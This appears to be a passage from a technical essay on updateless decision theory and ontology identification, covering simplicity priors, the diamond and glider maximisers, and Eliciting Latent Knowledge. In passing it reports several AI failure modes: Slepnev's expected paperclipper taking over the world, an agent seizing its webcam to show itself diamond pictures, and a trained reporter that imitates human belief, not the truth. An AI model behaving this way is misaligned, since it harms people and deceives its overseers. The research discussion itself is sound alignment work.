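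Garrabrant had the same intuition but distrusted it. In a comment on Benya's post, he described each world as an infinite string of bits that begins with a program. A short program begins more of these strings than a long one, so counting all strings equally already favors simple programs heavily. The weighting therefore need not be unfair to anyone, but it still depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines what the strings mean.

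Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people could use this method to rescue any theory. Suppose everything physically possible happens somewhere, and you believe a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. You could defend your belief by saying you give more weight to the copies of yourself whose solar systems contain such a teapot. He also suspected that Garrabrant did not really value simplicity, and would go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that an objective measure favors the simple ones. Garrabrant answered that he has a single weight for each world, and that an objective measure would replace his weight, not multiply it.

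Kokotajlo argued this further with a thought experiment in which society is split over which simplicity weighting to use, and the two camps expect different results from a huge particle collider. If weights are only values, the losing side can say that it happens to live in a more complicated world and never predicted otherwise. Under UDT, the result would still affect what both camps do next, but it would not show that either camp had been wrong, even though most people expect an experiment to do that.

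Dai was more cautious by then. He commented on Benya's post that Solomonoff's prior was only meant to be close enough to the correct prior that their predictions converge. Something similar may be true of care, because a brain contains a finite amount of information and so can't spread its care over the multiverse in a way that differs too much from a universal prior. An agent that uses such a prior would therefore look fairly reasonable to us, even though it has "the wrong values from our perspective".

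If a program of c bits can compute a person's weights, those weights exceed the universal prior's by a factor of at most about 2^c. A program that captured everything a person cares about would probably be very long, so this bound is loose and the two sets of weights could still differ enormously.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi keeps the caring view but rejects simplicity as its basis. He writes that he could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving the most dramatic a weight of one half, the next a quarter, and so on. He thinks simplicity appeals to people because they have already seen physics succeed, so a simplicity weighting is not really prior to observation. He estimates that only 0.1 per cent of his care follows mathematical simplicity.

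Matolcsi nevertheless expects to act almost as if the world were simple, because the world he observes looks as if it runs on a few physical laws, and worlds chosen for drama would rarely look that way. He guesses that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the way to influence worlds of some other kind is through a simple-looking one, and divides this by four because the story is so contrived. That leaves about 0.025 per cent for all the other worlds, against 0.1 per cent for the simple ones, so the other worlds account for a fifth of his influence. He then lowers that share to about 1 per cent, mainly because he has so little idea how to do good in those worlds.

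Matolcsi admits that the numbers are more or less made up, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If he put the chance at 10 per cent and made no further cut, the other worlds would account for 99 per cent of his influence at the same stage of the calculation. Observation can have much of the effect of a simplicity weighting, but only for someone whose starting weights already connect simple appearances with simple worlds.

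*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* also describes a perverse incentive in weighting moments by how easy they are to locate, as the Solomonoff measure does. A civilization could make its moments count for more by building the largest obelisk in the universe, because "near the largest obelisk" is a short description. Matolcsi would refuse to care about such tricks. A person can make that exception case by case, but a designer would have to write it into the agent's preferences in advance.

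Elias Schmied, in *PSA* (2026), finds both sides of this debate unsatisfying, because he thinks objective simplicity priors have strange consequences and existence shouldn't depend on what we prefer. He suggests having no measure. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he would use a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, and add up an action's effects over every possible reality. Schmied acknowledges that the total then depends on the order in which one adds the terms. He thinks the only principled order may come from a universal machine, in which case some version of the simplicity prior would return, along with the question of which machine to use.

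### Valuing a bit string

Even a full list of programs with agreed weights would not settle how the agent should evaluate them. In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, proposed using the universal prior for evaluation also. The designer picks a bit string that describes the shape of a paperclip, rather than defining paperclips in terms of an unknown physics, and tells the agent to make that string as probable as possible under the universal prior.

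This probability is a mathematical constant, but it depends on what the agent does. It is a sum over all programs that print the string, and some programs compute a universe that contains the agent and then print data from some part of it, so the agent's actions affect what they print. Suppose a 3-bit program prints the string whatever happens, while a 5-bit and a 6-bit program each print data from a different place in the agent's universe. If neither place matches the string, the string's probability is 1/8, or 8/64. If the agent makes both places match, the probability rises to 8/64 + 2/64 + 1/64 = 11/64. The agent has to find the programs that contain it, but the designer never has to specify which program computes our universe or define a paperclip in terms of our universe's physics.

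Slepnev expected an AI with this goal and an internet connection to take over the world and make it look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. It would be as willing as Hutter's AIXI to kill everyone, but unlike AIXI, it probably wouldn't destroy itself by mining its own processor for silicon.

The goal can also take forms that no weighted sum over separate programs can express. Slepnev's example is an agent that balances paperclips against staples by minimizing |P(A) − P(B)|, where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of a paperclip string A and a staple string B. Suppose two programs of equal weight each print either A or B, depending on the agent, and no other program prints either string. The agent wants one program to print A and the other to print B, so the better output for each depends on what the other prints. In the earlier example, the value of survival in one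 world likewise depended on survival in the other.

A reader objected that a description of a memory chip's quantum state looks nothing like the bits the chip stores. Another reader replied that a fairly short program could convert one into the other. The objector doubted this, because saying how to find and interpret the memory might often take more data than specifying both the universe and the memory's contents. The objector suggested running a computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and then trying to read its memory from the raw grid. The other reader conceded that the short program would work only for a universe consisting of nothing but the memory.

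If the objector is right, nearly all of the string's probability comes from programs that print it directly, and the agent can't affect those. The agent would still try to increase the small remainder, and what it built would depend on which ways of reading data out of the universe have the shortest programs. Paperclips might not affect what those programs print. Filling a memory bank with copies of the string could raise its probability with fewer resources than making any number of paperclips. The designer now has to find a string that short programs will print mainly when there are paperclips, instead of defining a paperclip in unknown physics.

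Slepnev considered the idea scary because well-meaning people might be tempted to use it. They could work out which computational descriptions of the brain correspond to happiness and ask an AI to make those more probable. He thought this could work, and might even be better than an AI with no regard for people, but would sacrifice many other things humans value. He asked anyone who invents a powerful mathematical intuition device not to use it to build "a paperclipper for human happiness".

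## The diamond maximiser: finding the valued thing inside an unknown program

Slepnev used a bit string to avoid defining a paperclip in terms of physics. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, instead picked a goal that physics can define. The task is to specify a program that, on a large enough computer, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He called this a difficult open problem even with unlimited computing power.

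Yudkowsky measured diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. By this definition, one of the five carbon atoms in neopentane, a flammable gas, counts as diamond because it is bonded to the other four. But nearly every atom in a real diamond counts, so an agent that maximized the total would have no reason to make neopentane. He asked only that the maximum be something people would recognize as diamond.

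With such a goal, the difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky also described an easier version in which the agent runs on a computer sealed off from its universe and meets no predictors or copies of itself. He thought the main remaining difficulty would be ontology identification.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides this difficulty into two problems. In the first, which the article calls the unknown substrate, the designer doesn't know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so doesn't know what a diamond really is. In the second, the unknown representation, the designer knows exactly what a diamond is but not how the agent's model of the world encodes one. Giving the agent a list of every possible program doesn't solve either problem.

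### What a predictor contains

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, has the second difficulty in a pure form. It considers every program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints predictions of its sensory data and rewards. It discards the programs whose predictions have failed, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that finish within time *t*.

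The programs print the predicted reward, so AIXI can compare actions without knowing how any program works. To make AIXI pursue diamonds, a designer would have to replace the reward with a count of diamonds, which the programs don't print. If the agent has a webcam, we know what a program's output means, because the output has to match the bits the webcam sends. Nothing similar tells us what the program's intermediate steps mean. The best predictor might model every atom in the world, but it could store the atoms as a list of positions, as a density at each point in space, or in some form no physicist has thought of.

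A program's output isn't enough to count the diamonds in the world it simulates. Suppose one program simulates a room with a diamond shut in a drawer, and another simulates the same room with the drawer empty. Both print the same webcam data while the drawer stays shut. If the designer instead rewards the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds, the agent can take control of the webcam and show them to itself.

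In an extreme example from Arbital, a program predicts the data by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and works out the next bits. To count the diamonds around the agent, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and find its concept of diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had already counted the diamonds. More computing power doesn't help, because the designer has not specified what to compute.

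UDT has one advantage over AIXI here, because its utility function takes a program's whole execution history as input and can in principle distinguish the full drawer from the empty one. But that history is only a long record of a machine's states, and the designer still has to write a function that finds diamonds in the records of programs that nobody has examined.

### AIXI-atomic

One way to avoid this problem is to fix the representation in advance. Arbital gives the example of programmers who understand atoms but not nuclei. Their agent's model represents each atom as a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is 6, so a carbon atom in diamond is a 6 followed by a list of exactly four 6s, and a short program can count such atoms. The resulting agent is called AIXI-atomic.

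1. It considers only simulated universes of classical atoms in this format, and gives each a prior probability.
2. For each universe, it works out what its webcam would show.
3. It updates the probabilities on what the webcam does show.
4. For each possible action, it runs the universes forward for a fixed period, counts the atoms of diamond, and averages the counts by probability.
5. It takes the action with the highest average.

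This needs two patches before it can run. Classical physics wrongly predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so the programmers add ad hoc rules to match their observations. A description of a universe of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is. The article therefore puts one indestructible computer in every simulated universe and gives the agent a fixed bridge rule that converts photons striking the webcam into data.

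Now suppose this agent runs in our universe and sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons, and would keep trying to make diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't draw that conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contain protons. The simplest atomic universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the atomic universe outside that computer. It is not obvious what the agent would do as a result, but there is no reason to expect many diamonds in our universe.

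A designer today would avoid this failure by using quantum physics. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and may find something more fundamental.

### Zero probability and constant utility

AIXI-atomic gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks. As Arbital points out, an agent that believed in such universes but assigned the same utility to everything that could happen in them would behave the same way as AIXI-atomic.

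For example, suppose action *a* makes 5 diamonds if the universe is atomic and none if it is quantum, while action *b* makes 4 diamonds in the first case and a million in the second.

| Agent | Probability of a quantum universe | Utility in a quantum universe | Expected utility of *a* | Expected utility of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out quantum universes | 0 | Any | 5 | 4 |
| Believes in them but is indifferent to what happens there | 0.999 | Always 7 | 0.999 × 7 + 0.001 × 5 = 6.998 | 0.999 × 7 + 0.001 × 4 = 6.997 |
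| Believes in them and counts diamonds there | 0.999 | Number of diamonds | 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 | 0.999 × 1,000,000 + 0.001 × 4 = 999,000.004 |

The first two agents both choose *a*. The second agent's expected utility is 6.993 plus a thousandth of the first agent's. The 6.993 is the same for every action because no action can change the physics of the agent's universe. The two agents therefore rank all actions the same way, provided they agree on the relative probabilities of the atomic universes.

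For UDT, leaving a program off the list therefore has the same effect as listing it with a constant utility. In Dai's additive formula, such a program adds the same amount to the total for every policy, whatever its weight. If a designer lists every program but writes a diamond counter that returns zero for any history not in the atomic format, the agent will act as if only the atomic programs were on the list. The agent can't correct this by learning, because S never revises its list or utility function.

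A less careful counter that searched every history for a 6 followed by four 6s might do worse. It would find accidental matches in programs that have nothing to do with atoms, and the agent would try to produce more of these matches.

### Models that people can read

Another remedy is to restrict the hypotheses to a form that people can interpret but that can still fit any computable data. Arbital's example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each depends on specified others at the same or an earlier time. In such a network, a designer can refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", a phrase with no clear meaning for an arbitrary program. But a network this general can also simulate a computer that runs an arbitrary program. If that is the simplest way to explain the data, the designer again has to find the diamonds inside an unknown program.

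The article's hope is therefore a richer language of objects, causes and categories, in which the best explanation of the data would already include diamond as a category. The designer would still have to find that category. They could search for one that fits a description, such as things made of three kinds of parts, six of each, and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. Or they could define diamond as whatever caused a set of labelled photographs. The article warns that a distant superintelligence could exploit the second method by simulating many copies of the agent, so that the most probable cause of the agent's data becomes whatever the superintelligence chooses.

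If several categories fit, the agent could ask its programmers. It would then have to find them in its model, and an agent that defined them as made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields. An unnamed commenter on the article calls this difficulty artificial, because the agent could relearn what a programmer is under the new physics by whatever method it first used. The commenter thinks the diamond example's simplicity tempts people to specify a world model by hand, which nobody expects to work for real goals. This is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic. It applies less to UDT, in which the utility function must cover every program before the agent observes anything. The designer would have to build the learning method into the utility function and make it work inside every program on the list.

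Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025), a recent project of this kind, proposes to compress a large body of data into the shortest possible description, with length measured in a language people can read, such as Python. If some stranger language suits the data better, the compressor must first define that language in Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of steps that people could follow one at a time, each simple given the ones before it. Defining the language with an opaque neural network would take more space, because each of the network's parameters would add to the length.

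This depends on the universe having a suitable structure. Ruthenis's evidence is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet understand a great deal by breaking it into parts. Much of the method is also missing. Ruthenis thinks learning an abstraction from well-chosen data is tractable, but has not formalized how to recognize the same object in different data, such as a pattern that drifts across a grid of cells. The problem of choosing the data is almost untouched. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* finds a related gap in existing formalisms, which assume the division of the world into variables that ontology identification is supposed to derive.

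Models with several levels are another remedy. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than track every atom. If "diamond" belonged to the level of chemistry, a discovery about quarks might not affect it. But according to Arbital, there was no known proposal for assigning probabilities to such models, even with infinite computing power. Such an agent would also run into the problem early, because it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics.

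### Is carbon-14 carbon?

The remaining remedy is to let the model change, then adjust the goal to match, which the article calls utility rebinding. A diamond maximiser that discovered nuclei would redefine "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" and apply its old utility function to the new objects. People do this using common sense, but Arbital had no candidate formula for it. De Blanc's translation method, which a later section covers, is one attempt.

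Even a good formula might require value judgements. The original goal treated all carbon atoms alike. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it finds that most carbon nuclei have six but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds but is heavier, and it slowly decays into nitrogen. The agent could count every nucleus with six protons, or only those that also have six neutrons. The original goal does not settle which, and the choice affects what the agent does, since under the narrower rule it would have a reason to sort the isotopes. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have specified that.

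The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about it, because our concept of a person developed around whole human minds. The article suggests first working out how to rebind the goal as if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and separately working out how to detect borderline cases and ask about them. The abstract of a University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), goes further, treating ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that need different methods. Some of these problems come from changes in the level of detail, and others from changes in the physical or social context.

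For UDT, the designer must decide in advance about carbon-14 and also about near-carbon in universes whose matter nobody has imagined.

### Training a model to report on diamonds

Another approach is to use machine learning to train the connection between a goal and a model instead of writing it. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* outlines how simple training techniques might produce an AI that values diamonds and makes many of them. Turner does not require the AI to maximize diamonds, so his plan would not provide the utility function that UDT needs.

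*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses a narrower problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The problem is how to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and report whether the diamond is really there.

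If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the reporter could look through the positions inside the vault. A reporter that translates the predictor's state in this way is called a direct translator. But people can train a reporter only on cases they can judge for themselves, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe, does equally well on those. The two reporters give different answers only in the cases that matter, where the video would fool the person.

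Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favor the translator, and tried to find a counterexample to each. Training could penalize complexity, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translation may be even more complicated if the predictor works in terms of quantum fields and people think in terms of solid objects. Training could instead penalize reporters that rely on the predictor's finished forecast, because the simulator needs the finished video. But if a thief disables the camera first, that settles what people will believe before the theft happens.

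The Alignment Research Center, the authors' organization, then offered prizes for further ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but it also gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state barely changes. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while barely changing the text.

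*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of this difficulty is unavoidable when training judges an agent only by its behavior and has no preference among equally capable agents. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, such training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not cover training that also looks inside the agent. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so ontology identification would be a further difficulty.

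In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Alex Flint and co-authors ask what would follow if someone found an automatic method. They suppose that people give the method correct answers to a limited set of easy cases. The method must never answer yes when the truth is no, and it must answer yes to at least one case outside the set. One could then add the new cases to the set and run the method again. If suitable predictors can always be found, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

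Flint and his co-authors doubt that this is possible, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people want it for. A diamond mirrored atom by atom is still a diamond. A dog mirrored the same way would look healthy but then starve, because it could not live on any food on Earth. Flint and his co-authors ask how a method trained on ordinary dogs could learn, from answers to purely factual questions, that reflecting a dog matters and rotating it doesn't.

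One reader showed that the process could improve forever without getting far. In the example of identifying Hungarian essays about astrology, each round might only learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Another reader argued that the surprising conclusion comes from assuming that suitable predictors can always be found. The authors agreed that they had no formal proof of impossibility.

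A further reply was that the method could return "ambiguous" in doubtful cases, and a planner could aim only for futures in which the diamond is clearly safe. This seems enough for guarding a vault. But for UDT, a program in which every outcome is ambiguous has constant utility, so including it on the list makes no difference to what the agent chooses.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when one model's concepts are certain to have counterparts in another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, and the parts are independent once that variable is known. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses.

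She has this guarantee exactly when she could work out her variable from either part alone. If she can, its value is information that the two parts share, and Bob's variable has to contain all such information. If she can't work it out from one of the parts, Bob might use that part as his variable, and it would not determine hers. Temperature roughly meets the condition for two separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, since she could work it out from either region and their detailed states are otherwise almost independent. De Blanc's agent, whose goal was a temperature, might therefore find a counterpart to it in its new physics.

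The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, but it gives no method for finding Alice's variable inside Bob's model. It is also still unknown whether a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent always implies a deterministic one. According to an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that it does, but their proof had a fatal flaw. *The Plan*, a review of this research, calls natural latents a major foothold but reports that the research's main focus shifted elsewhere in 2025.

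*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that a neural network trained with the LeJEPA method recovers the world's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, if they follow a bell curve and change over time in a certain regular way. Someone could then read the variables off the network with a simple formula, once they had worked out which one. Among the worlds the paper considers, the guarantee holds only for the bell curve, which doesn't describe a yes-or-no fact such as whether a diamond is in a vault.

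Both results start from observations, and Wentworth and Lorell's also requires the two agents to agree on how to divide those observations. An arbitrary world program has no part labelled as an observation, so a designer applying either result to UDT would first have to find the observations inside the program.

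## The glider maximiser: bringing a physical theory into UDT

Kosoy proposed a way to value things inside arbitrary programs without first finding out how each program represents them. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, which averaged utilities over all infinite binary sequences, worked out this method for an agent whose whole world is a simple cellular automaton. A second post, also from February 2015, added a physical theory.

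The automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It consists of an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead, that all update together at every tick of a clock. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. The starting pattern determines everything that follows. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, the game is Turing complete, which means that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation, so the game could contain an agent.

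### Counting gliders

A change in one cell can affect only the neighbouring cells at the next tick, so influence spreads no faster than a chess king moves. Conway called this the speed of light, according to Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*. From a single cell, influence can reach 9 cells after one tick, 25 after two and (2t + 1)² after t. This growing region is the forward light cone, V. Kosoy's agent wants gliders inside the cone and cares less about later ones:

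U(h) = Σ βᵗ × n(h, t), summed over all ticks t.

Here h is a history of the grid, n(h, t) is the number of gliders in V at tick t, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, a glider at tick 10 counts about a third as much as one at tick 0. Keeping two gliders in existence forever is worth 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 20.

The discount keeps the utility bounded even though the cone keeps growing. With β at 0.9, the discounted number of cells in a cone that starts from one cell adds up to 7,210. Each glider needs five live cells, so no history can have a utility above 1,442. Without a bound, the average over all sequences would almost always diverge, because a computable utility can grow far faster with program length than the universal prior's weights shrink.

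Kosoy also ruled out utilities that drop suddenly in the limit. Her example is an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. It can always delay the press without losing utility, so it may never press the button. Histories in which it presses at tick 10, 1,000 or 1,000,000 all have utility 1, but the later the press, the closer the history is to the one with no press, which has utility 0. The glider utility satisfies Kosoy's condition because two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility.

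### Releasing the agent from its world

This utility is defined only for histories of the Game of Life. Kosoy wanted to "release" the agent, so that it would look for the Game of Life anywhere in the physical universe and maximize gliders there.

She first fixes an encoding f that pairs every history of the cone with one infinite binary sequence. The simplest encoding lists the cells in a set order and writes 1 for live and 0 for dead. It covers every way of filling the cone, including those that break the rules, so every sequence decodes to some history, though usually to noise.

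She then separates the cells that follow the rules from those that don't. A cell follows the rules at a given tick if its state is the one the rules produce from the previous tick. If W is the set of these cells and x is a sequence that decodes to the history h, its utility is

U(x) = Σ βᵗ × (gliders in W at tick t − α × cells of V outside W at tick t),

where α is a positive constant. The agent wants many cells to follow the rules and many gliders among those cells. Because the penalty applies cell by cell, one exception doesn't spoil a history. If a cosmic ray flips a cell at tick 10 and the game carries on from the altered state, only that cell breaks the rules. With β at 0.9, this costs 0.35α, plus the value of any gliders that the change destroys.

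One reader asked whether this formula could recognize a Game of Life running on his computer. Kosoy replied that it doesn't have to. Suppose one program prints a description of our universe, and another extracts the game's cell values from that description and puts them in f's format. The list already contains every such extractor, so the designer never has to write one. The list also includes the program that runs the first and then the second. The extractor is fairly short because the computer encodes the cell values in a natural way, so the combined program has a significant weight. As with Slepnev's bit string, the agent's actions affect what this program prints.

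The agent therefore cares about every possible way of reading gliders out of the universe, and cares more about the simpler ways. Kosoy compared this to the science-fiction writer Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which a mind can exist as a pattern scattered across unrelated events. As a result, the agent may not need to run the Game of Life at all. The rules are short, so an extractor could read just a starting pattern from somewhere in our universe and compute the later ticks itself. Writing a pattern full of gliders in an easily described place might then be worth as much as simulating it. This hardly matters for gliders, but Kosoy suggested extending human preferences in the same way, from the model of the world that people are born with or form in early childhood, and people would care a great deal whether the agent protected lives or wrote descriptions of them.

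The list of world programs also weakens the discount on later gliders. With β at 0.9, a glider at tick 1,000 counts about 10^−46 as much as one at the start. But if a version of the program that starts printing at tick 1,000 is 15 bits longer, it has 1/32,768 of the original's weight. Gliders near the start of that version's output count almost in full. Kosoy concluded that a UDT agent would care a lot about the distant future even if its utility function assigned little or no importance to it.

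### How much depends on the encoding?

The designer chooses f, and many other encodings would also work. Suppose g is like f but writes 1 for dead and 0 for live. Adding a translator that flips every bit turns a program that prints a history in f's format into one that prints it in g's. If translation takes K extra bits in either direction, switching encodings changes a history's weight by a factor of at most about 2^K, or about 1,024 for a 10-bit translator. Kosoy concluded that the choice of encoding matters only marginally.

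The commenter who had pointed out that no observation will correct a mistaken utility also suggested that someone could design f so that gliders appear only in universes with some silly property, which the agent would then pursue. Kosoy replied that f pairs histories and sequences one to one, so it can't create or destroy information, and some programs will print gliders whatever f is. She compared f and g with a third encoding, in which a cell's state depends on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For an agent that lives in the Game of Life, the three encodings turn the same history into very different sequences, but the agent's actions have much the same effect on the number of gliders in each case.

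The critic then described how an encoding could control the agent. An agent with limited information can nearly always imagine infinitely many worlds in which a given silly action would produce more gliders. If f made the sequences for those worlds 20 bits easier to produce, their weight would rise about a millionfold, and the agent would take the silly action. Such an encoding need not be much longer than a description of the silly action. Kosoy accepted that the weights depend on f, but said that an encoding that controlled the agent this way would have to be about as complicated as a universal machine that did the same.

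### Where the work is done

The same critic's main objection was that physics describes the lowest level of the world, while a glider on a computer screen exists several levels up, above transistors and software. If f has to find gliders in the physics, most of the difficulty is in defining f. If the universal prior has to find them, it will probably produce models of physics alone, or models with higher levels that differ from the ones people use. The formula could instead count only universes whose raw bits already contain the Game of Life in the right format, with no exceptions even for cosmic rays, but that would be a very strange condition, and random noise might sometimes pass for a Game of Life history.

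Kosoy thought the critic was treating the sequence as a record of the agent's observations, as in ordinary Solomonoff prediction. In her approach, the sequence has no fixed relation to any description of the physical universe. The agent's choice depends only on the programs that print its universe in a format f can read.

This answers the worry about noise well. A program that prints noise regardless of what the agent does adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Noise also rarely follows the rules of the Game of Life. In a random sequence, each cell has an even chance of matching the rules, so a patch of 25 cells follows them for four ticks with a probability of 2^−100, or about 10^−30. The formula subtracts only a small penalty for each exception to the rules, such as a cosmic ray.

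The answer is less complete on levels, which Kosoy promised to address in the follow-up. Her method relies on extractors that nobody has to write, but it counts all of them, including those that find gliders where people wouldn't look. The Game of Life has exact rules that rule out most false readings. The careless diamond counter, which searched for a 6 followed by four 6s, had no such test. To use Kosoy's method for diamonds, a designer would need a model of atomic behaviour strict enough to reject accidental matches but loose enough to fit our universe approximately. Even then, an agent could score well by storing a convincing record of atoms that behave this way.

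The critic preferred a different method that gives every hypothesis access to a built-in simulator of the Game of Life. Hypotheses that used the simulator would be shorter, so a designer could find the best one and see what it used the simulator for. But a hypothesis could include its own simulator and be only slightly longer, especially if the real cells sometimes deviated from the rules. The designer could make the built-in simulator need less computation, or make it supply information about the cells that was unavailable elsewhere. The critic admitted that both tricks have serious flaws.

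### What a physical theory adds

So far the agent's calculation doesn't refer to any particular physics. Real agents form theories from observations and act on those theories. Kosoy, then posting as Squark, addressed this in *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015). A UDT agent can use a theory to approximate a sum that would otherwise cover every sequence, but it can't use the theory to remove worlds from its list.

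In the exact calculation, the value of a policy is

value(policy) = E[average of U over all sequences | the agent follows the policy],

where the average uses the universal prior and E is an expectation under logical uncertainty. Suppose the agent's observations lead it to a theory, T. For simplicity, Kosoy lets the agent choose only how to act in universes where it makes these observations, whereas a full UDT agent would plan for every universe at once. A first guess at the approximation is

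value(policy) ≈ C + E[average of U over the worlds T describes | the agent follows the policy].

The constant C stands for all the universes in which T is false. These universes stay on the list and keep their weight, but the agent assumes that its policy doesn't affect what happens in them, so it can leave C out when comparing policies.

This assumption can fail in a variant of counterfactual mugging. If T leaves the result of Omega's coin toss open, the average includes both results, and the agent still pays. But suppose Omega lives in a universe where T is false, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would hand over $100 after seeing evidence for T. The exact sum includes that payment. The approximation treats it as part of C, so the agent refuses, just as if it had updated on T.

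The average over T's worlds also needs weights. Physical theories often specify how the world changes from moment to moment but not how it began. Kosoy calls such a theory incomplete for this purpose. To complete it, the agent needs a cosmology, a measure over initial conditions. Her example of a complete theory is a cellular automaton's rules plus the statement that each cell starts in an independently random state.

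The cosmology can change the decision even when the physical rules stay the same. Suppose an agent in the Game of Life can build a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The gun is worth 100 if the surrounding grid is empty and nothing if debris destroys it. The agent could instead safely make a few gliders, worth 30. If the cosmology gives a probability of 0.9 that the surroundings are empty, the gun's expected value is 90 and the agent should build it. If the probability is 0.2, the gun's expected value is only 20 and the agent should make the few gliders. The exact sum already weights initial conditions through the universal prior, so a good cosmology has to approximate those weights.

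### When the goal and the theory use different encodings

This approximation doesn't work even with a cosmology, because T describes worlds in an encoding that is natural for T, while the sequences that matter most in the exact sum are in an encoding that is natural for U.

Suppose that 1 means live in U but dead in the theory. U is then evaluated on the negative of every world, where empty space is filled with live cells. Each has eight live neighbours and should die at the next tick but doesn't, so every cell appears to break the rules. Now suppose that the agent fills the grid with alternating rows of live and dead cells. Each live cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each dead cell has six and stays dead, so the stripes never change. Their negative is the same pattern shifted by one row, so it also follows the rules. The agent would therefore rather cover the grid with stripes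 than send gliders through empty space.

Kosoy's solution, "ontology decoupling", uses a set of translation programs, including one that copies its input unchanged. The universal prior already contains every program that computes a world in one format and then translates it into another, with less weight for longer translators. The agent can therefore treat the prior as a sum over translators, applied to hypotheses that are not themselves translations of something else. It then moves the translators from the worlds to the utility function:

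U′(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) × U(p(x)), summed over the translators p.

The corrected approximation averages U′ instead of U over the worlds that T describes.

For this to work, the translators must be easy to compute. In ordinary probability theory, the expected value of twice a number is twice its expected value. Under logical uncertainty this isn't guaranteed, because doubling a number is an extra computation. But doubling is so easy that Kosoy expects the rule to hold approximately, and she assumes the same of translators that are easy to compute. The set of translators must also be large enough to include one from T's encoding to U's.

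Here is how this works for the gliders and stripes in a patch of 100 cells at a single tick, ignoring the edges. Four gliders use 20 live cells, leaving 80 dead ones. Nearly all of the dead cells seem to break the rules when U reads them in negative. Let α be 0.01, and suppose the copying program is 1 bit long and the bit-flipping program is 3 bits.

| Translator | Weight | Score for four gliders | Score for stripes |
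|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every bit | 1/2 | About −0.8 | 0 |
| Flip every bit | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | About 0.1 | 0 |

With the copying program alone, the agent prefers stripes. With both, it prefers gliders.

In a case like this, Kosoy expects the correct translation to dominate, meaning that it accounts for most of the difference between policies. Here it does so only narrowly, by 0.5 to 0.4. If α were 0.02, the gliders' total would be about −0.3, and the agent would go back to stripes. The longer the correct translator, the smaller α must be for the gliders to win. At 20 bits, α would have to be below about one ten-millionth. Kosoy requires only that α be positive, but when the agent can affect how lawful the world looks in a wrong translation, her conclusion holds only if α is very small. Setting α to zero would remove the problem in this example, because cells that break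 the rules would then count for nothing.

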